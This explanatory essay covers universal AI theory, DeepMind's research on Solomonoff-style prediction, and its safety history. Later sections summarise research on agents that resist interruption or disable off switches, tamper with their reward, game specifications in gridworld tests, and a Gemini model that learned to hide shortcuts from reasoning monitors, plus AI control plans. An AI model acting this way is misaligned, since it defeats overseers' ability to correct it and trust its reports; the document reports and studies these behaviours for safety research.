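Precup and Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", also worked on a paper about what reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the present situation and action. Suppose the task is to keep pressing the same one of two buttons in a room, whichever it is. If always pressing left and always pressing right must both receive the maximum reward, each press has to receive the same reward, so alternating receives the maximum too.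 A reward that depends on the past avoids the problem because it can be given only for presses that match the first one. Both AIXI and "Reward is enough" allow such rewards, so the result limits common practice more than it limits either theory.

The supporters' later descriptions were more modest. Slides for a course at McGill University, where Precup teaches, call the paper a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better summary. Sutton also tried to clarify the position in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Stephen Hanson, who began by remarking that the paper read like a white paper.

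### The turn to human text

DeepMind's most general system, the Gemini family of models, came from a different method. The models first learn to predict text, images and other recorded data. Further training, some of it with rewards, then makes them more useful. In 2021, two and a half years before Google DeepMind released Gemini, Silver and colleagues had argued that training on human data could not be enough for general intelligence, because a system trained this way would be limited mostly to what people already know how to do.

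Gemini does most of its learning through prediction, before it has any goal in AIXI's sense. Solomonoff induction, which Legg's thesis covers, is also pure prediction, and some DeepMind researchers later studied language models as data compressors. But Gemini's knowledge comes from what people have written and recorded, which AIXI was not supposed to need.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accepted that language models had reached a "sweeping level of generality", but argued that the next advances would come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Such an agent would operate continuously over a long period rather than in short conversations, and would act in the world through more than text. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a person's heart rate or exam marks, not only from a human judge's opinion of its answers. It would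 also plan by predicting the consequences of its actions.

This is the programme of "Reward is enough" with a practical starting point. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, links the essay to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove mathematical theorems. AlphaProof began with human mathematics, then practised on millions of problems, with a proof checker verifying whether its proofs were correct. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, reinforcement learning is also used to train the newer language models that reason at length before they answer. By 2025 such systems combined human data and reward, so the question had become how much of each to use.

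Silver has since left DeepMind to work more directly on learning from reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that his start-up, valued at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. One of the new co-founders is Junhyuk Oh, who designed the value prediction networks that preceded MuZero. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, described the firm as "anti-LLM", meaning that it rejects large language models as the main route to superintelligence.

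Sutton has also started a company, where he wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his co-founder, believe that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent has to keep correcting a rough model throughout its life. AIXI is based on the opposite assumption, that the true environment is already among its hypotheses. Sutton's assumption is surely the more accurate one for any machine that could be built.

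### What Hassabis and Legg think is missing

Legg and Hassabis kept using language models but thought they lacked more than episodic memory. Legg told Patel in 2023 that these models were a kind of world model and that real creativity would need search on top of them. He gave the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, which found the move by searching even though it looked unlikely based on human games. AIXI has the same basic design, a learned model with a search over it, although Legg credited AlphaGo for the lesson.

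In interviews and talks up to early 2026, Hassabis named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as the main gaps, and he often added a better model of the physical world. AIXI has most of these abilities by definition. It learns from every observation for as long as it runs, and it plans as far ahead as rewards count toward its goal. But the definition doesn't explain how to get these abilities with a reasonable amount of computation. Someone who had never heard of AIXI could also write much the same list after using a chatbot that forgets what it learned the day before.

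## Where did universal AI theory continue in DeepMind's research?

Universal AI theory continued at DeepMind mainly through about a dozen researchers who studied how closely neural networks can approximate Solomonoff induction. Other people from Legg's and Hutter's academic circles joined the company, but most of them worked on other topics.

### The people

Legg thanked four future DeepMind colleagues in the acknowledgements of his thesis. Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul were in a reading group that checked most of the text for typos and unclear passages. Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau were among the researchers whose discussions had helped him. Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt joined DeepMind later, after doctorates under Hutter in Australia, and Hutter joined in 2019.

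| Researcher | Earlier link | Main work at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Daan Wierstra | Legg's reading group | The Atari program DQN, generative models |
| Tom Schaul | Legg's reading group | Reinforcement learning |
| Alex Graves | Legg's colleague in Switzerland | DQN, neural networks with added memory |
| Joel Veness | Lead author of the MC-AIXI paper | Atari tests, compression, universal prediction |
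| Laurent Orseau | Discussions with Legg | Search methods, safety, universal prediction |
| Tor Lattimore | Hutter's doctoral student | Theory of exploration |
| Jan Leike | Hutter's doctoral student | Safety, until he left for OpenAI in 2021 |
| Tom Everitt | Hutter's doctoral student | Safety, causal models of agents |
| Marcus Hutter | Legg's supervisor | Universal AI |

Wierstra and Graves co-wrote DeepMind's first Atari paper with five others, and it drew little on universal AI. Both were experts on neural networks, a speciality of the institute where Legg wrote his thesis. His years there probably did more to bring DeepMind good colleagues than to win supporters for AIXI.

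At DeepMind, Lattimore became best known for his work on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. These are a simpler version of the exploration problem he had worked on when he designed BayesExp, the agent that explores more than AIXI would. The player still has to balance trying machines to learn their payouts against playing the one that seems best, but theorists can prove how quickly a method learns.

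Only Hutter, Orseau and Veness made universal AI a large part of their work at the company. Legg took part occasionally, for example as the last of 24 authors on a 2019 report, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, which supplied much of the theory for the later work on universal prediction.

### A good predictor is a good compressor

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used large language models to compress files. Hutter, Orseau and Veness were among the authors. The method relies on a link between probability and file size that Claude Shannon established in 1948. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for it. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, one with 1/8 costs three, and one with 1/1024 costs ten. For a whole sequence, the costs add up:

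$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to symbol $x_t$ after seeing the earlier ones.

A technique called arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. Delétang and colleagues illustrate it with the word "AIXI". The coder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the range further. The coder then sends just enough binary digits to identify the final range, here 0101010. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps to recover the word.

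Developers also minimise the sum above when they train a language model to predict text, so they are training it to compress text as well. A compressor can likewise be used to predict text. If adding one letter to a text makes its compressed file two bits longer, and adding a different letter instead makes it five bits longer, the compressor in effect treats the first letter as eight times as probable.

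Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. gzip is a general-purpose compressor, PNG is for images and FLAC is for sound.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
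| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, including the model | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either set of numbers, even though it was trained mainly on text. It processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it had to pick up the patterns of a photograph or a voice from very little data. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, reduced text to 17% but made the images more than twice as large. Chinchilla was much bigger and was trained on more varied text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

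### Does the size of the model count?

The last row of the table adds the model's size to that of the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total for one gigabyte of data is about 140 times the original size. On images, the model saves 10.5 percentage points compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of images to make up for its own size.

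Universal AI counts the program's length as part of the compressed size, because Kolmogorov complexity includes the instructions for unpacking the data. Solomonoff's guarantee also includes program length, since it says his predictor needs at most as many bits to encode the data as any rival computable predictor, plus the length of the rival's program. If that program is 140 gigabytes long, the guarantee is weak until there is a great deal of data.

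Another way to count is to have the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on the data as it arrives, so that they would need to share only a short training program. Delétang and colleagues note that this gives large networks better results, but both sides would have to do all the training, which takes a great deal of computation. Their uncorrected figures measure how well past training prepared Chinchilla for new data, and don't show that the model found a short description of anything.

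Delétang and colleagues also trained a series of small networks and found that, with the correction, each amount of data had a best model size. Beyond that size, the extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

In a follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks that could compete with ordinary compressors even after this correction. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, and on mixtures of these. Even small models could learn to handle several kinds of data well, but unlike the large ones, they generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training.

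### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction requires a prior and a rule for updating it. Nobody builds either into a language model, but a series of papers argue that a network can learn both through training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews these papers.

Suppose, for example, that developers train a network to predict the next toss in millions of short sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence comes from a different coin, and every degree of bias is equally common. The network can't memorise the coins, so to minimise its loss it must estimate each coin's bias from the tosses so far. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best prediction for the probability of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is 4/5 if the first three tosses are all heads. Bayes' rule gives exactly this answer if all biases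 are equally likely at the start.

The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from task $\nu$. The mixture of all the tasks is $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, and the average loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

$$\text{loss}(\rho) = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data using $\rho$ instead of $\xi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\rho$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$. So a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must predict as a Bayesian would, with the training shares as its prior. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and all the updating happens as it processes a new sequence.

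If random programs generate a network's training sequences, with shorter programs appearing more often, the prior is Solomonoff's universal prior. A network that learned perfectly from such data would carry out Solomonoff induction.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this in practice. They generated random programs in a variant of BF, the tiny language Legg and Veness had used for their intelligence test in 2011. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and write up to 256 symbols. Most random programs produce nothing of interest, so the researchers changed the probability of each instruction, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that this preserves universality as long as every program still has some chance of appearing.

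They trained five types of network in three sizes. For comparison, they also used data from random trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW, the early approximation of AIXI, and from 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

The trees provide the clearest test because context tree weighting, the prediction method that Veness and his co-authors built into MC-AIXI-CTW by hand, gives the best possible predictions for them. The neural networks learned from examples instead. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched these predictions almost perfectly, and the LSTM, an older type, came close.

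Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a rough limit based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks did better than this limit, although they never saw the programs. Larger networks generally made smaller errors, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests.

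The results were weaker on tasks and sequence lengths outside the networks' training. Transformers trained on random programs became only slightly more accurate at the 15 other tasks. When the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. The failure on longer sequences seems more serious for the comparison with Solomonoff, because his guarantee covers sequences of any length and the Transformers had learned to imitate the ideal predictor only at the lengths used in training.

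Random programs also have little to do with human interests. One could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but no one will ever find it by random sampling. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that books, code and conversations suit human tasks much better, and they suggest that a language model's ability to learn from its prompt could be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. They cannot guarantee that even their own networks share that method's universality.

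### Where the argument fails

The argument that training produces a Bayesian predictor assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictions and that training finds them. Real networks only approximate these predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, by Li and Teng, who work outside Google, shows that how much this matters depends on the task.

If the network's loss is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum, its squared error increases by at most $0.69\,\eta$ on average, with each task weighted by its share of the training data. But the increase can be very large for a single rare task.

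The proof constructs a deliberately bad predictor. After an opening that occurs in one training sequence in a million, the predictor guesses at random for the next 10,000 symbols. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, which would be hard to notice in training. But in a task that always starts with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, the 10,000 random guesses produce a total squared error of 5,000.

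A language model could therefore do very well on average and still fail badly at an unusual task. Li and Teng prove that this can happen, but they don't show how often real training leads to it. They propose giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a group of tasks makes up 1% of the data, the extra error on those tasks from imperfect training is at most on the order of $100\,\eta$, however rare they were originally. This also supports Grau-Moya and colleagues' earlier proposal to mix random programs with human data.

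### Must a general agent contain a world model?

AIXI has a world model by definition, but DQN did well at Atari games without a separate one. Some researchers hoped to reach general intelligence the same way and avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a general agent must contain a world model. All four authors, including Everitt, worked at Google DeepMind.

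Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and never changes over time.

The agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability $P$ of moving from one state to another after a given action. The error of this estimate $\hat P$ is at most

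$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the true probability is one half, the goals have up to 101 steps, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate is then within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If the agent achieved only 10% of the best rate, the goals would have to be about nine times as long to give the same accuracy.

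In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. It can aim for an action to have a certain result at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or more than $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent will choose the more likely option. By changing $k$ and noting where the agent switches, an observer can estimate the probability of the result.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. They still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the model improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

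One might object that the theorem assumes much of what it proves, since an agent that always makes good bets about how often something will happen must have information about how often it happens. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too. This partly answers the objection, but the goals still have to depend on the probabilities in some way. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model to be perfect at goals that concern only the next step. The theorem doesn't cover DQN either, because DQN learned to maximise one score in each game and couldn't accept new goals.

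The result shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses its model to plan. The original proof also applies only to agents that see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to settings with hidden information and randomness.

The theorem supports one part of AIXI's design, the learned world model. It gives no reason to prefer the universal prior, and its proof relies on much simpler environments than Hutter's.

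### Agents that belong to the world they predict

The AIXI model separates the agent from its environment. AIXI considers every computable environment but isn't computable itself, so none of these environments can contain another AIXI. The theory therefore has trouble with two AIXI agents that try to predict each other.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem. Most of them were on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and Hutter was the only one from Google DeepMind. Their agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. To allow for several such agents, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device.

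Predicting oneself can change what seems rational. Suppose two identical programs must each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it earns more points whatever the other program does. An agent of the new kind reasons that its twin will probably make the same choice, so it expects about 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

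Critics of this reasoning, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, object that one program's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarity between agents is a real feature of the world that an agent should use. Their version of the universal prior even favours universes with similar agents, because one short program can describe both. In practice, an agent that wrongly takes a rival for its twin could cooperate and get nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually act in a way that is close to the best response to their own beliefs, which is weaker than proving that the agents are right about one another.

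*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a different change to AIXI. It lets the agent pursue goals other than reward, partly because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense. Like the theory of embedded agents, it extends the mathematics but doesn't offer a system that could run at large scale.

### Did the theory guide DeepMind's systems?

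The group behind this research was small compared with Google DeepMind, which employs thousands of people. Eleven people wrote "Learning Universal Predictors". All of them had also worked on the compression paper, and five of them wrote the 2026 review.

Most of the theory also came after the systems it helps to explain. Chinchilla already existed when Delétang and colleagues tested it, and developers had long trained language models to minimise the same loss. The world-model theorem came six years after MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it.

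The 2019 report on meta-learning set out the Bayesian account of learning from many tasks a year before GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made learning from examples in a prompt widely known. The theory was therefore not just an explanation after the fact, but it did not prescribe training a very large network on internet text.

Genewein and colleagues reached a similar view in *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote. They say that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and compare it with thermodynamics, which isn't enough to show an engineer how to build a modern engine. But they think the theory adds some justification for training large predictors on broad data. Following AIXI would mean adding explicit planning to such a predictor, and they leave open how far today's AI agents already do this. They say the case for taking the present approach all the way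 to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive.

The proposal to mix random programs into a language model's training data is probably the theory's best chance to guide a system directly. Developers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the extra data and one without. Grau-Moya and colleagues expected the extra data to improve future models, but they did not run this test on a large language model.

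## What did DeepMind do about the dangers Legg had warned of?

To limit the dangers of AGI, DeepMind's founders asked Google for independent oversight of the technology, and Legg led a team that studied how to make powerful AI systems do what their makers intend. Google never granted lasting independent oversight. The early papers from Legg's team were about idealised agents, some of them much like AIXI, but the team's most influential work was on training neural networks with human judgements.

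### The sale to Google

Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023). A few weeks after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines, Musk described the company to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. His investment may therefore have helped DeepMind find a buyer.

Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis disliked raising money and that Facebook offered more than Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't seem to think that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Google could promise enough computing power, and in January 2014 it agreed to pay about $650 million.

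According to Metz and colleagues, the founders attached two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board would oversee any AGI the company built. Hodson reported in 2019 that lawyers had written an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. One of his sources said that all three founders sat on the board. Google and DeepMind declined to name its members, according to the encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind*.

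In principle this was strong protection, but such a clause has no effect until somebody decides that a system counts as AGI. Twelve years later, people still disagreed about whether any system did. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it had not, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*.

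### The board met once

Musk hosted the board's meeting at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. Metz and colleagues describe a presentation by Suleyman called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and replace so many jobs that the public would turn on Google, and he argued that the company should share its wealth with people who lost their work. Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, thought the worries were overblown, and Page agreed, expecting AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. The board did not meet again.

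Mallaby's account focuses more on what two of the guests did next, as Hassabis saw it. Hassabis had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in good faith. In Mallaby's words, they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him". In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hoffman was among its backers. Musk also had his own reason to distrust Google, because Page had called him a "speciesist" for worrying that machines might replace people.

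The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the board had the wrong members. Several ran Google, which the board was supposed to restrain, and others were rich enough to compete with Google.

### Six years of talks

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders began to seek more legal independence. Metz and colleagues write that the founders tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google responded with higher pay and more stock for them and their staff.

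In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had called off the talks and that Hassabis had told his staff in April. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

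By Mallaby's account, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. In 2017 DeepMind also opened a research unit called Ethics and Society, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser, but the unit had no power over Google. In December 2019 Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google, so the talks lost one of their strongest advocates more than a year before they ended.

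The founders had little to bargain with because Google owned the company. Their only real threat was to leave, but then they would have needed someone else to pay for the computers. They had sold DeepMind largely because they couldn't find another funder in 2014.

Google did not keep the ban on military use as its general policy either. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. When he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

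### Hiring people to work on safety

Legg talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He told TIME in 2023 that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable applicants were thinking beyond the technology of the day. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

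Finding people willing to work on the problem was much harder. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013. The researcher had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time, because giving up his other research might have hurt his career.

The technical safety team that Legg led then grew, partly by adding people from Hutter's circle who already knew the mathematics of universal agents. Their background affected what the team studied first. AIXI has no computing limits, so any trouble it causes must come from its goal or its situation, and more intelligence would not fix it.

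### Can an agent learn not to mind the off switch?

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016. They considered a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to stop the robot and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets for going outside, so it may learn to stay inside. A cleverer robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

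Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as something that temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one the operator forces on it, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\theta_t\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t\, I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

$I(h)$ is 1 when the operator wants to interrupt the agent and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the interruption works at time $t$. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, even as $\theta_t$ rises towards 1.

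Only some common learning methods meet this standard. Suppose the robot earns 1 for fetching a box, 0.6 for sorting and nothing when it is stopped. A method called Sarsa values a situation by the action that actually follows. Half the time that action is a forced stop, so Sarsa values going out at about 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot stays in. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's first Atari program, values a situation by the best action available there. Outside, that is still fetching the box, so the value stays at 1 and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change. They proved the same for an uncomputable agent in the style of AIXI, but only in environments without randomness and only if the agent explores more than AIXI does.

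The result requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. The robot can learn the value of fetching a box only if it sometimes gets to finish, so interruptions must occasionally fail, which is a drawback in an emergency button, and $\theta_t$ can approach 1 only slowly. The theorem also describes what the agent learns in the long run from experience of a small world it can fully observe. It doesn't cover an agent that has read about off switches and works out in advance that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task.

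### Agents that tamper with their reward

A universal agent's reward is a signal from its surroundings, so the agent may find a way to tamper with it. Mark Ring and Orseau had pointed this out in 2011, before Orseau joined DeepMind. They gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", which let it rewrite its own inputs. The agent would use the box to give itself perfect reward, and would then act only to survive.

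Everitt, Orseau, Hutter, Legg and Victoria Krakovna, another DeepMind safety researcher, studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, the agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one, for example because of a faulty sensor. They proved that without further assumptions no agent can do well. An agent cannot tell from its observations whether a place that seems to give high reward is really excellent or only has a broken sensor. Any agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

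One partial remedy is to have the agent accept a high reward instead of seeking the highest. Suppose 100 places all give high rewards, but the highest comes from a worthless place with a broken sensor. An agent that maximises reward goes there and stays, while one that picks at random among the 100 ends up there only one time in a hundred. This works only if really good places are common and broken sensors are rare, and it gives up the maximisation that defines AIXI.

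Later in 2017 the team turned such problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike, Legg and six others, contains eight problems set in tiny grids. In several, the agent receives one score as its reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they really want. In one, the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping on a certain square makes them all look watered while they dry out. In another, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is present only half the time. The researchers tested two of the best learning programs of the day, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

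Legg's universal intelligence measure depends only on the reward an agent receives, so an agent that cheats successfully in the tomato world counts as more intelligent than one that waters the plants. By 2017 his team was studying cases where the reward does not match the real goal. This seems to be the most important correction that DeepMind's safety research made to the theory.

### Learning what people want

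If nobody can write down a reward that captures what people want, a program might learn one from their judgements. Legg, Leike and another DeepMind researcher worked on this with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, and Tom Brown. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a person watches pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and says which is better. A neural network learns to predict rewards that fit these choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it assumes that the person will prefer the first with probability

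$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. The program then learns by trial and error to collect the predicted reward. Although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip, a simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The method did not remove the old problem, because the person watching could be wrong just as a sensor could. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

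Even so, reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Legg didn't expect it to be enough. He told Patel in 2023 that a language model's first answer is like a person blurting something out, and that training on feedback resembles correcting a bad habit. He wanted a system that lists its options, predicts the consequences of each, judges them by ethical principles that society has chosen, and then acts, while people check its reasoning. He thought this was more robust than just rewarding good behaviour, which Patel suggested might teach a model to deceive.

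The first part of this plan is close to AIXI's design, with ethics in place of reward. Patel objected that a superhuman system might understand ethics perfectly and still not care about it. Legg proposed to keep checking that the system follows the principles at least as well as a group of human experts. That helps as long as people can follow the system's written reasoning and it reflects how the system actually decides.

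### The 2025 plan

Google DeepMind set out its overall approach in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Legg co-wrote. The paper divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developers' wishes), honest mistakes, and harm from interactions among many people and systems where no single one is at fault. Its technical proposals deal with misuse and misalignment.

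The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train a model with good goals, partly by using AI systems to help people judge answers that are too difficult to check unaided. The second is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, in case the training has failed. Legg had told Patel that trying to contain a really capable system was "probably not a winning strategy". The plan puts more weight on containment than he had, though as a backup.

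The plan assumes that AGI will come from methods much like today's and that abilities will grow without very large sudden jumps, so that developers can test each safety method on slightly weaker systems first. Most of the plan would need rethinking if a small change in design produced a huge leap in ability. Legg left that possibility open in his 2011 answers.

The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* praised the company for writing down a plan at all and for answering objections in detail over 145 pages. However, Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the safety report for that model weeks after releasing it that spring, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

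### What happened with Gemini 4 Argon

By October 2026 Google was routinely checking a commercial product for the problems from the small square worlds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risk of losing control of the model and examines it for specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose, as in the tomato world. A section headed "AI Control", the plan's second line of defence, covers monitoring and prevention.

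Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. But in rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading.

Dragan and Popa also describe an accident that bears directly on Legg's idea of checking a system's reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, which taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

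This supports Legg's worry about reinforcement and shows how easily training can spoil the check he preferred. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that written reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception. They saw a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 凤凰网 reported, and thought that competition could weaken companies' incentives to keep reasoning readable. They suggested that regulation could help.

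### Legg's estimate of 70%

In 2023 Legg gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. "I have a feeling this is doable," he told TIME. He argued that researchers had dealt with many of the early worries, such as whether a machine could understand human values at all, but that pessimists hadn't changed their minds in response. He does not appear to have published a newer figure.

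He also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the two events were independent, there would be a 15% chance of reaching 2028 with AGI and no solution. They probably aren't independent. Legg thinks an ethical system needs good reasoning and a good model of the world, so some progress on AGI is also progress on safety, which would make that outcome less likely. But a sudden advance in AGI would make it more likely by leaving less time for safety research.

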